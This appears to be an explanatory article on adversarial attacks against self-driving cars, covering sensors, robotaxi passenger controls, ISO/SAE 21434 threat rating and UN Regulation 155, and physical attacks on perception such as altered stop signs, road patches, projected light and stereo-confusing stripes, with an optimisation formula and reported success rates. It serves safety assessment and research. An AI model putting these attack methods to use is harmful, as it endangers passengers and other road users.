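# Adversarial attacks on self-driving cars and how the people inside respond

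## How a self-driving car senses the road, steers and carries people

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which sensors and software do some or all of the driving. Some need a driver who watches the road throughout. Others carry paying passengers across a city with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2026), an American robotaxi company, reports nearly 200 million miles driven this way. An adversarial attack on such a car is a deliberate attempt to mislead or obstruct it. Methods include altered road signs, false laser or satellite signals, written commands, tampered screens and standing in the car's way. The outcome depends on the car and on the people inside, who may not notice that anything is wrong and may not have a brake pedal.

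### The reference ride

How much a sensor error matters depends on how much room the car has. In the reference ride, an imagined trip, a driverless taxi 1.9 m wide travels at 50 km/h in a lane 3.5 m wide, with two passengers in the back.

A taxi 1.9 m wide, centred in a 3.5 m lane, has 0.8 m to spare on each side. An attack that shifts the car's estimate of its own position sideways by 0.8 m can put its side on the lane line. A heading error of one degree can do the same in 3.3 seconds at 50 km/h, because the car drifts sideways at 0.24 m/s.

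Stopping takes more room. At 50 km/h the taxi covers 13.9 m every second. Allow 0.5 s before the brakes bite, then braking at 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road:

distance = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 6.9 + 16.1 ≈ 23 m

If the software detects an obstacle only 15 m ahead, the taxi still hits it at about 35 km/h. Another half second of delay adds 7 m to the stopping distance. A false obstacle is also dangerous, because the taxi brakes just as hard when nothing is there, with two people in the back and perhaps a lorry behind.

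### One second of driving

Suppose a delivery van has stopped 30 m ahead, partly in the taxi's lane. The taxi needs 23 m to stop, so it has 7 m, or half a second, to spare.

The cameras record the light that the van reflects and produce flat images rich in colour and detail, which the software relies on to read signs and traffic lights. Cameras do not measure distance, so the software has to estimate it from geometry. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, trace poor images to glare, bad weather, damaged lenses, dead pixels and errors in the processor that turns raw pixel values into a picture.

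LiDAR sends out pulses of laser light and times the echoes. A pulse takes 0.2 microseconds to make the 60 m round trip to the van. Many echoes together form a point cloud, a three-dimensional scatter of dots. Dark and mirror-like surfaces return little light, and according to *AD$^2$* (2026), gaps between the scanner's layers make the point cloud sparse. Reviews differ somewhat on how well LiDAR works in bad weather. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates it as poor in heavy rain, fog, snow and dust, level with cameras. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) credits it with accurate detection in many adverse conditions, but also warns of heavy rain, fog and snow.

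Radar uses radio waves a few millimetres long. The usual automotive design transmits a chirp, a tone that rises steadily in frequency. An echo returns after a delay, so its frequency is lower than that of the tone now leaving the antenna, and the difference grows with the object's distance. Comparing successive chirps also gives the closing speed. Radar works in the dark and in most weather, but its picture is coarse. Metal reflects the waves strongly, while wood lets almost all of them through. Waves that bounce off other surfaces on the way can produce a ghost object, a detection where nothing exists.

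Ultrasonic sensors measure distance by timing echoes. An echo from the van would take about 0.17 s to return, during which the taxi would move 2.4 m. In practice, these sensors are used only for parking and other close-range work. Waymo also fits microphones that pick up sirens. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars, with overlapping views up to 500 m away (Waymo, 2024).

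Two more instruments measure the car's own position and motion. A satellite receiver works out an absolute position from the timing of signals from several satellites, but the signals are faint, and tunnels and tall buildings block or reflect them. An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation and needs no outside signal, but the software must add up its readings over time, so small errors accumulate. If nothing corrects it, a constant error of 0.1 m/s², about a hundredth of gravity, produces a position error of 0.8 m in four seconds, which is the whole side margin of the reference ride.

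Software then turns the sensor data into motion, starting with perception. A neural network, a model that has learned from many labelled examples, draws a box around the van in the camera image and assigns it a label and a confidence score. Another finds a three-dimensional box in the point cloud. Sensor fusion combines information from the two sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish early fusion, which merges raw or lightly processed data, from late fusion, which matches finished detections. A late-fusion system projects the LiDAR box onto the image and divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the result exceeds a set threshold, the system treats the boxes as the same van.

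Localisation works out where the taxi is, often to within centimetres. A typical program estimates the position from the inertial unit and corrects the estimate with satellite fixes and a detailed map, giving more weight to whichever source is less uncertain at the time. Prediction estimates what others will do next, for example that the van will probably stay put but a cyclist behind it may swing out. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands. Khan and colleagues point out that each stage relies on the output of the one before it. If perception misses the van, planning can work correctly and still treat the road as empty.

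Some newer systems have fewer visible stages. An end-to-end driving model uses one learned model to turn camera images directly into steering or a planned path. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, can help a driving system reason about an unusual scene.

Waymo argues that LiDAR and radar compensate when a camera's view is limited. This is persuasive for rain or dirt, because the same rain does not affect every sensor equally. Possenti and colleagues caution that sensor fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying which one is at fault. Khan and colleagues go further and treat the rule that reconciles conflicting sensor readings as a target in itself. Unlike rain, an attacker who knows the rule may be able to satisfy it.

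### Faults and attacks

ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part or system to fail. A fault may produce an error, meaning a wrong value, and the error may lead to a failure, in which the part stops doing its job. Possenti and colleagues also count fog and glare as faults, although strictly speaking these are conditions that a working sensor cannot handle.

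An attack is intentional, but its symptoms can be identical to those of a fault. A missing echo, for example, may come from a failing laser or from a person who suppressed it. Faults occur without regard to timing, but an attacker can choose the bend, the hour and the weather, so the frequency of faults on the road is a poor guide to the danger from attacks.

Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal that it registers as real. Jamming means drowning out the real signal so that the sensor gets no usable reading. *Human Factors in the Cybersecurity of Autonomous Vehicles* (Linkov, Zámečník and colleagues, 2019) applies both terms to messages sent to cars, where spoofing means sending false data or a false identity and jamming means sending radio noise. Software can detect the gap that jamming leaves, but good spoofing is harder to detect because it produces a plausible reading.

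An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model produce the wrong output, such as a stop sign with a few stickers on it. The camera may record the sign accurately. The error occurs in the model, so checking the camera for faults would not detect it.

### Who can take over

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the common vocabulary for automation. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a system that can drive wherever a typically skilled person could). ISO's equivalent, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is awaiting revision. In an attack, the most important difference between the levels is whether anyone aboard can take over.

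At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to correct its mistakes immediately.

At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, such as traffic jams on motorways, and the person in the driver's seat does not have to watch. They must respond to a request to intervene, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds to give them time. In one of SAE's examples, a radar stops detecting objects reliably, so the system asks the person to take over and slows down meanwhile. This works for explicit failures, which produce a warning, but after a silent failure the person gets no warning and no request to intervene.

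At Level 4 nobody aboard has to do anything. When the system cannot continue, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition. The car may stop on the hard shoulder or in its lane. Some Level 4 cars have a steering wheel, so a passenger in the front seat may be able to take over, but the design does not depend on this. Nobody can take over in a robotaxi without controls. If the driving system itself is disabled, for instance by a total loss of power, other parts of the vehicle stop it wherever it is.

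A driving automation level describes what the manufacturer says a feature is designed to do. Nobody measures the level on the road, so a Level 4 label is not evidence that a car can withstand an attack.

People outside the car may help. SAE uses the term remote assistance only for advice to the car. In its example, a car stops in front of an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car still does the driving, unlike in remote driving, where a person elsewhere steers or brakes in real time. Used more broadly, the term remote assistance also covers staff who talk to passengers.

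### What a robotaxi passenger can do

Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes a car with two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Riders start the trip on a touchscreen, which also has a support button and a Pull Over button. A Stop button between the ceiling lights, for emergencies only, requests an immediate pull-over, ends the ride and connects the cabin to support staff. The staff talk to riders through a microphone and speakers and may use the cabin camera. Each door has a lever that mechanically releases the door when pulled all the way up. If a rider does this during a trip, the car stops in its lane as soon as it safely can, though at high speed it might pull over instead.

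Zoox, another robotaxi operator, puts a touchscreen at each of the car's four seats and an emergency call button above each row. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) warns that this button reaches the company, not 911, and that the car pulls over only when conditions are safe. After an unexpected stop, riders should stay belted and wait for the car to move or for staff to call. Two emergency handles open the doors if riders cannot reach anyone.

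Waymo riders can use a Support button and a pull-over option on the screen or in the app, but the only controls they may use are the screens, seats and windows, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. Since August 2026, riders in Waymo's Ojai cars have also been able to ask a voice assistant to pull over, according to Android Authority's *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (2026). Waymo also tells riders that the car may stop in the road if it determines that this is safest.

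Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* describes nearly all the tools riders have to control the car as indirect. A pull-over button, for example, only sends a request to software that uses the same sensors an attack may have fooled. The mechanical door release is the main exception, but using it at 50 km/h would be dangerous. Stopping also doesn't help when the trouble is outside the car, as when people have blocked robotaxis and stranded the riders.

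### Trust and situation awareness

Whether a passenger uses any of these buttons depends partly on trust. The Trust in Automation questionnaire, listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), defines trust as a user's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of an automated system". The database's reviewers judged that the final questions do not capture that definition, so the scores may not measure trust as defined.

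Trust is an attitude, and reliance is the behaviour that may follow from it. Naiseh, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, explain that people who trust automation too much use it in situations it cannot handle safely, while people who trust it too little miss out on its benefits. They also warn that a questionnaire given after a study may miss what people felt during it.

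The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving, which Holthausen, in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, built and tested, asks about one event instead of automation in general. Respondents rate six statements from 1 to 7, which *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) lists in full. In paraphrase they are:

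1. During this event I had trust in the system.
2. My own driving would have been better than the car's.
3. The car coped so well that I could have turned to something else.
4. What happened was risky.
5. The car's judgment was safe.
6. The car responded suitably to what was around it.

Agreement with the second and fourth statements points to less trust, so calculating a single score requires subtracting those two marks from 8 before averaging all six. For example, a passenger on the reference ride who feels the taxi brake hard for no reason might answer 3, 5, 2, 6, 3 and 2. The adjusted marks are 3, 3, 2, 2, 3 and 2, which average 2.5 out of 7. In the 2022 study, participants filled in the scale right after each of six videos, while the event was still fresh, but watching a video put nobody at risk.

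Researchers can also measure trust through behaviour. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) combined the scale with a count of how often people agreed with the car's decision, before and after they saw what it did. Researchers can also record when drivers take over. Passengers without controls cannot take over, and they may sit still because they trust the car or because they are resigned, so their calm is weak evidence of either.

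Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. On the reference ride, a passenger with situation awareness would see the van, understand that it blocks the lane and expect the taxi to brake. Unlike trust, situation awareness can be scored as right or wrong. Researchers commonly measure it by pausing a simulated drive without warning, blanking the screen and asking where the other vehicles were and what was about to happen. Because the pause interrupts the awareness being studied, some researchers track eye movements instead, which show where a person looked but not what they understood.

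## Listing who could interfere with a ride and rating the risk

Testing every attack on every sensor would take too long, so an assessor first has to decide which threats to test. The usual method in the car industry is threat analysis and risk assessment, part of ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. It gives each threat a risk value from 1 to 5.

### From asset to risk value

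Suppose someone alters a stop sign on the route of the reference ride. ISO/SAE (2021) define four terms that an assessor would use to describe the problem:

1. The asset is something of value with a property worth protecting, such as confidentiality, integrity or availability. Here it is the integrity of the taxi's reading of road signs.
2. The damage scenario is the harm to a road user. The taxi enters a junction without stopping, and a lorry hits it.
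3. The threat scenario is the potential cause. Someone alters the sign so that perception misses it.
4. The attack path is the set of deliberate actions involved, from preparing the alteration to fixing it to the sign.

Passengers count as road users, so the two people in the back of the taxi matter even though they neither drive nor own it. In *Asset Identification and Impact Rating*, a software vendor's guide, Bühl suggests checking that the assessor can say, for each asset on the list, which property fails, what happens next and who suffers.

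The assessor then rates the damage as negligible, moderate, major or severe in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational (the loss of vehicle functions) and privacy. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, explain that the safety level must come from ISO 26262, but that assessors have to work out what many of the other levels mean. Accounts differ on how to combine the four ratings. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe a weighted sum in which safety and financial damage count ten times as much as operational and privacy damage. Bühl writes that companies choose their own rule and usually take the highest rating, which is the rule used below.

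Feasibility measures how easy the attack is. One approach adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, access to the target and equipment an attacker needs. More points mean a harder attack. In the version that Abouelnaga and Jakobs take from EVITA, an earlier vehicle security project, a layman scores 0 for expertise, a proficient person 3 and an expert 6. In the worked example below, a total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

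If several attack paths lead to the same damage, the easiest one sets the rating. If one path needs several steps, EVITA rates it by the hardest step. The second rule matters for self-driving cars because fooling one component does not guarantee harm to the whole system, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*. An assessor who considers only how easy it is to fool a camera will overestimate how easy it is to cause a crash.

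Companies may choose their own matrix for turning impact and feasibility into a risk value. The worked example uses this one:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Finally, the maker decides what to do about each risk. Benyahya and colleagues list four options: reduce it with a safeguard, accept it, share it with a third party such as an insurer, or avoid it by removing its source, for example by keeping the taxi off a certain street.

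### Who could interfere, and what they want

Sorting attackers by the access they need helps an assessor avoid missing any. Someone at the roadside needs the least access, and can alter a sign, shine a light at a camera or step into the road. They may want to cause a crash, frighten people or show that they can. Abouelnaga and Jakobs list gaining a reputation as a hacker among the common motives, along with provoking an accident to commit insurance fraud.

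An attacker can also stay outside the car and send it false laser, radar or satellite signals, but needs equipment that can produce them. The signals could make the taxi stop for an obstacle that isn't there, or mislead it about its position so that it leaves its lane or goes off course. A robber might use a false position to send the passengers somewhere quieter.

Other attackers need physical access to the car. They might be mechanics or vandals, but robotaxis also carry unsupervised strangers all day, who could tamper with the cabin before the next passengers get in, steal data or plug in an infected device. Someone could also trick staff into loading malicious software.

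An attacker in the car's network or supply chain could be an outsider who breaks into a server, a dishonest employee or a supplier that delivers compromised parts. They might lock the screens and demand a ransom, or change the destination. One break-in could affect a whole fleet, so EVITA's severity scale rates harm to several vehicles higher than harm to one. The ISO/SAE standard does not cover servers outside the car, although assessors may consider them, and for a robotaxi they clearly should. The EU's NIS Cooperation Group (2026) favours national rules that let governments restrict high-risk suppliers in critical supply chains or exclude them, but its advice is not binding.

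A crowd can interfere with a ride without any technical skill. Protesters may want to stop the service, thieves may want the passengers' money, and people who surround a car for fun may mainly frighten the passengers. *Interaction Attacks as Deceitful Connected and Automated Vehicle Behaviour* (Fossa, Paparusso and Braghin, 2024) describes how one automated car could manipulate another just by the way it drives, relying on the other car to work exactly as designed. It also notes that pedestrians can exploit the same predictability by stepping into the road, knowing the car will brake.

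A risk analysis can easily leave out people who block a taxi on purpose, because they don't break into any system. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise when a working system is not good enough for the situation, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. It excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Deliberate blocking could therefore fall between this standard and the separate one for cybersecurity. An assessor can prevent this by treating the availability of the ride as an asset.

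### Four threats to the reference ride

The ratings in this table are illustrative judgments, not measurements. A severe safety impact means a life-threatening injury, and a major operational impact means the ride fails.

| Threat | Assumed damage | Impact | Feasibility | Risk | If the assessor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered stop sign | A lorry hits the taxi in a junction | Safety severe; financial and operational major; privacy negligible | Medium (14 points) | 4 | One point fewer makes feasibility high: 5. If the taxi's map also lists the sign, so that it only brakes late, impact is moderate: 2 |
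| False position | The taxi drifts into oncoming traffic | Safety severe; financial and operational major; privacy negligible | Low (24 points) | 3 | A proficient attacker could do it within a month, 15 points: 4. Other sensors correct the position and the taxi only slows, moderate impact: 2 |
| Frozen or false passenger screen | Riders cannot use the screen to stop, and a message demands money | Operational major; safety, financial and privacy moderate | Medium (18 points) | 3 | Other buttons still work, moderate impact: 2. A frightened rider opens the door in traffic, severe impact: 4 |
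| Person standing in front | The taxi stays stopped with its passengers inside | Operational major; safety moderate; financial and privacy negligible | High (0 points) | 4 | The delay is short, moderate impact: 3. The person attacks the passengers, severe impact: 5 |

The sign attack scores 14 points because it is assumed to need up to a month of preparation (4), an expert (6), restricted information about the car (3), brief access to the sign (1) and ordinary equipment (0). The false position scores higher because it is assumed to need up to six months (10) and specialised equipment (4). The screen attack is assumed to need a month, an expert, brief access and ordinary equipment, but also sensitive internal information (7). Standing in the road scores zero on every factor.

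The feasibility scores for the sign and the false position are both one point from a boundary. If an assessor adds one point to the false position, its feasibility drops to very low and its risk from 3 to 2. Assigning the points takes judgment, such as whether an attacker needs one month or two. Bühl considers impact even more subjective, because feasibility at least breaks down into factors that people can argue about. Shared catalogues of ratings would help, although he expects them to make ratings consistent, not objective.

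Not having a driver also changes the ratings. EVITA adjusts the safety risk for how well a human could avoid the accident. In a case about false speed limits, Abouelnaga and Jakobs assume that a sensible driver could cope. That assumption would be wrong for the two passengers on the reference ride, who have no brake pedal. Benyahya and colleagues consider existing methods in general ill-suited to Level 4 and 5 cars for the same reason.

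The table also helps the car maker choose a treatment. A safeguard that makes an attack harder lowers its feasibility, and *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) describes planned guidance that would let car makers tell suppliers how hard an attack should be. But the altered sign still has a risk of 2 at very low feasibility, because its impact is severe. To reduce that risk further, the maker has to limit the damage, perhaps by having the taxi slow down at every junction. When someone blocks the car by standing in the road, limiting the damage is almost the only option, since nobody can make that difficult to do. Staff who quickly talk to the passengers and call the police would help more than cryptography.

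### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires of makers

Using ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes a risk assessment a legal condition for type approval, the official permission a vehicle model needs before sale in many countries. The manufacturer must first hold a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system, which covers development, production and the years when the cars are on the road.

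For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test the protections. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle itself or together with the manufacturer. These tests focus mainly on risks that the assessment rated as high, so an underrated threat may also escape testing. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor for attacks and report at least once a year.

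An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider, including false satellite messages, interference with sensors, unauthorised replacement of sensors, insiders and compromised parts. It does not name altered road signs or people blocking the car, but manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk.

The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles, trailers and, since an amendment, motorcycles and other light vehicles, provided they have at least one electronic control unit. In the EU, it has applied to new types since July 2022 and existing types since July 2024, with later dates for small production runs, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the VCA, the UK's approval authority. Great Britain has applied it to new types since 1 June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The United States is not party to the UN agreement behind the regulation,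 so robotaxis there do not need this approval.

Manufacturers do not have to use ISO/SAE 21434 to comply with the UNECE regulation. The regulation mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what approval staff should know, although VCA considers the two a close match.

Robotaxi operators remain a weak point. The regulation requires manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers, but operators are customers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a log of regulatory documents, the UK warned in April 2026 that an automated car could receive unauthorised requests from an operator under cyberattack. The UK proposed that manufacturers identify these risks and tell operators what security is expected of them. The UN task force discussed the proposal that month.

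### Where fear and lost trust fit

Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions* that the standard's four impact categories (safety, privacy, operational and financial) miss part of the harm. Participants in their simulated robotaxi reported less trust and felt less safe after an unannounced route change or a ransom message on the screen. The researchers conclude that assessors should rate these effects too.

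The existing method leaves some room for this. Abouelnaga and Jakobs note that assessors can add a category if they justify it. In their speed-limit case, they rate "confidence loss in the system" as an operational impact of the highest level. UNECE's list of possible impacts ends with an open entry, "Other, including criminality".

The operational damage category doesn't capture passengers' fear well. If a taxi's screen falsely announces that the brakes have failed while the taxi drives normally, the passengers may be terrified, but the only function affected is the text on the screen. An assessor who judges damage by the functions affected would rate this the same as a wrong arrival time. If that rating is negligible, the risk stays at 1 however easy the attack is.

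The other categories only partly account for passengers' fear. The safety level follows ISO 26262, which is about physical injury, so fear counts only if it leads to injury, for example if a passenger opens the door in moving traffic. Assessors should list that case as a separate damage scenario. Financial damage could include fares lost when frightened customers stay away, but only if the assessor counts harm to the operator. Bühl notes that the standard requires ratings only for harm to road users.

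The argument of Alam and colleagues is therefore stronger for fear than for trust. Fear is itself a harm to passengers, and some attackers want to cause it. Lower trust can be sensible, as when a passenger trusts a hacked taxi less, so not every drop in trust should count as damage.

A fifth category for passengers' distress would close most of the gap without any change to the standard. At medium feasibility, the risk of the false brake warning would rise from 1 to 2 if the assessor rated the distress as moderate, and to 3 if major. A major distress rating would not change the risk of the frozen screen in the table, because its operational impact is already major.

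A company that adds distress as a category would have to set its own severity thresholds, including how much distress counts as major, preferably before it rates its first threat. The simulator study can't supply those thresholds, because its participants answered on five-point scales after rides in which nobody was in danger, and a lower average does not show where one severity level ends and the next begins.

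## Testing the cameras against altered signs, patches, light and stripes

The altered stop sign scored 4 in the risk table on the assumption that the alteration works. To test that assumption, an assessor needs to know why a few stickers can change how a model classifies the sign, and whether the effect lasts through a car's whole approach to a junction.

### Why a small change can flip a model's reading

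The sign classifier in a car's perception system gives an image a score for each type of sign and picks the type with the highest score. Each pixel slightly raises or lowers every score. Ordinary dirt changes the scores in both directions, so most of its effect cancels out, but someone who knows the model can choose changes that all move a score in the same direction.

In a much simplified model, the score for "stop" minus the score for "speed limit 45" is a sum of 10,000 pixel brightnesses, each between 0 and 1 and each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. If the difference is 1, the model reads "stop". Changing every pixel by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the difference reduces it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, so the model reads "speed limit 45" instead. Random changes of the same size would typically move the difference by only about 0.02. Real networks are not simple sums, but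 they respond to small changes enough like one for the same thing to happen.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wrote the search for such a change as an optimisation. In its general form, the task is to find the change δ that maximises

E[ J( f(x + T(M·δ)), y ) ] − λ‖M·δ‖

- x is a photograph of the sign, and y is the correct reading.
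- f is the model, and J is its error, which grows as the model moves away from the correct reading.
- M is a mask that keeps the change on the surface of the sign.
- T tilts, shrinks or turns the change to match the sign in each photograph.
- E is the average over many photographs, taken at different distances and angles and in different light.
- ‖M·δ‖ is the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily size counts against it.

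This is the change that, for its size, most raises the model's error on average. Eykholt and colleagues wanted to cause one particular misreading, so their version minimises the error measured against that misreading. It also penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

Outdoors, a change's average effect across many images matters most. A camera that takes 20 images a second on the reference ride records one every 0.7 m, or about 43 over the last 30 m before a sign, and no two are alike. The sign becomes six times as wide in the image between 30 m and 5 m. A change that works on one photograph may depend on fine detail that vanishes when the sign covers fewer pixels or a cloud passes. Averaging favours changes that work across these differences, which tend to be coarse and easy to see. Faint noise that works on a saved image may not register on a camera, so a test on saved images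 is weak evidence of what would happen on the road.

### From stickers to projected light

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier misclassified it as a different sign in 100% of the photographs from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The researchers had built their own classifiers, one of which labeled 91% of its ordinary test images correctly.

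A classifier receives an image already cropped to the sign, whereas a detector must first find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed that the result carried over to detectors, but Eykholt's group soon extended its method to a widely used detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on the sign reader of a commercial car. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) tested a dotted sticker placed on the camera instead of the sign.

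Lane keeping is harder to attack because one bad image barely moves the car. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) calculated that, with the steering limits of the system they studied, fooling a single image shifts the car by at most 0.3 mm at 72 km/h. An attack therefore has to fool the system over many consecutive images, while the car's own drift changes the view. They designed a patch that resembles a dirty road repair and tested it against OpenPilot, an open-source Level 2 system, in 80 scenarios from recorded drives. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 s, their figure for an average driver's reaction time. The attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of scenarios and took 0.9 s or less on average.

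In a simulator, the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck every time. Sato and colleagues also fed the recorded attack into a real car, which hit dummy obstacles in all 10 trials with automatic emergency braking on. These results are strong evidence about the software but weaker evidence about how a printed patch would work on a real road in rain and traffic, which neither experiment included.

Attacks that use light leave no trace on the sign. *SLAP* (2020) projected patterns onto a real stop sign indoors, in room light of 120 to 600 lux. The projector added roughly 800 lux, and the range of colours it could produce shrank as the room became brighter. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux on sunny afternoons, and the *SLAP* projector would add about 3% to that. Projection is therefore mainly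 a threat at night or in covered places. *Adversarial Color Projection* (2022) notes that an earlier laser attack was sensitive to errors in where the beam landed.

Reflected sunlight avoids the brightness problem. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes a team that reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, after which a model classified it as an 80 km/h sign. Other teams have used shadows, or reflective patches that are inconspicuous by day and work only under headlights. The survey also describes LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice. Many cameras record an image row by row, so the flicker leaves stripes across it. Testing only in daylight, or relying on people to spot the interference, would miss some of these attacks.

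### What happened with production cars

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent car models from top-selling US brands. They put up altered stop and 25 mph signs on the roof of an empty car park and drove past at 5 mph (8 km/h). They rebuilt three published sticker attacks and computed each against two public models, since the cars' own software is secret. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign. The researchers ran each combination three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

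The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 never did, so the overall attack success rate was 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models the attack had not been built for. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, which still read the altered speed limit signs.

This is partly because some cars remember signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed it. Because such a car needs only one clear view, an attacker must keep a real sign hidden all the way to the junction but has to make the car detect a false sign only once.

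Wang and colleagues turned this into a formula. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let f be the chance that the attack works in any one of them. Then:

hidden sign: f^m

false sign: 1 − (1 − f)^m

With f = 0.8 and m = 5, hiding a sign succeeds in 33% of approaches and showing a false one succeeds in 99.97%. The researchers also tested the three published attacks outdoors against the models they were designed for. Averaged over distance, the attacks hid the sign in 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% of frames. After the researchers accounted for memory, these figures fell to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. One of the three papers also proposed a false sign, which had a success rate of 64.2% against models it was not designed for, compared with 12.4% for the same paper's hiding attack.

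But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car that the stickers fooled had it and the car without it resisted every attack. Differences between the cars' models and the public ones probably matter too, but the researchers could not inspect the models inside the cars to check.

Road speed could also change the result. Suppose a car can read a sign from 30 m and needs one second to memorise it. The approach contains about 13 one-second stretches at 8 km/h, but only about two at 50 km/h. If an attack works 90% of the time in each stretch, it hides the sign in 24% of slow approaches and about 80% of fast ones. This calculation treats the stretches as independent, which is doubtful for fixed stickers, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. A slow test understates the danger of hidden signs at road speed and overstates the danger of false ones.

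The result also depends on how the test defines success. One published attack hid the sign in every frame between 25 and 30 m, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m. By the display measure, a car that first reads the sign at 10 m has resisted the attack, even though the taxi on the reference ride needs 23 m to stop. Whether a late reading leads to a crash depends on the rest of the car, but the test should at least record it as a failure to read in time.

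### Patches that work on unfamiliar detectors

Attackers usually cannot obtain a car's software, so recent work tries to make patches that fool models the patch designers have never seen. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised one patch against two detectors at once, adjusting the weight of each during optimisation. They scored detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a detector finds and labels objects.

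On a large set of everyday photographs, three detectors averaged 28.3 points with the patch in place. Plain patches also lowered detection, so the researchers included them as controls. The detectors averaged 50.5 with a white patch, 54.2 with a grey one and 56.3 with random noise. The pattern therefore lowered the average by about 22 points more than a white patch did.

That average includes the two detectors used to design the patch, so only the third, SSD, tests whether the patch transfers to other detectors. SSD scored 32.1 with the adversarial patch and 52.1 with the white patch, so the attack did transfer, at least in digital images. Zhu and colleagues also printed patches and photographed them on vehicles outdoors and near people indoors. They report high success in these tests but illustrate them with pictures and don't say how many trials they ran, so the tests give little evidence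 of how often the patch would work on a road.

Patches can also make camera-based detectors report an obstacle where there is none. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes posters that do this while blending into the road surface. Tests with physical posters confirmed the effect.

### Stripes and stereo depth

Some cars estimate distance with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted, and a larger shift means a closer object:

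distance = focal length × spacing between cameras / shift

With two cameras 0.3 m apart and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the position of the delivery van 30 m ahead shifts by 2,000 × 0.3 / 30 = 20 pixels between the two images. If the van has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 10 or 30 pixels matches almost as well, because the stripes line up again, and the software may choose the wrong one. Choosing 30 pixels puts the van at 20 m and makes the taxi brake hard, while choosing 10 puts it at 60 m and the taxi carries on.

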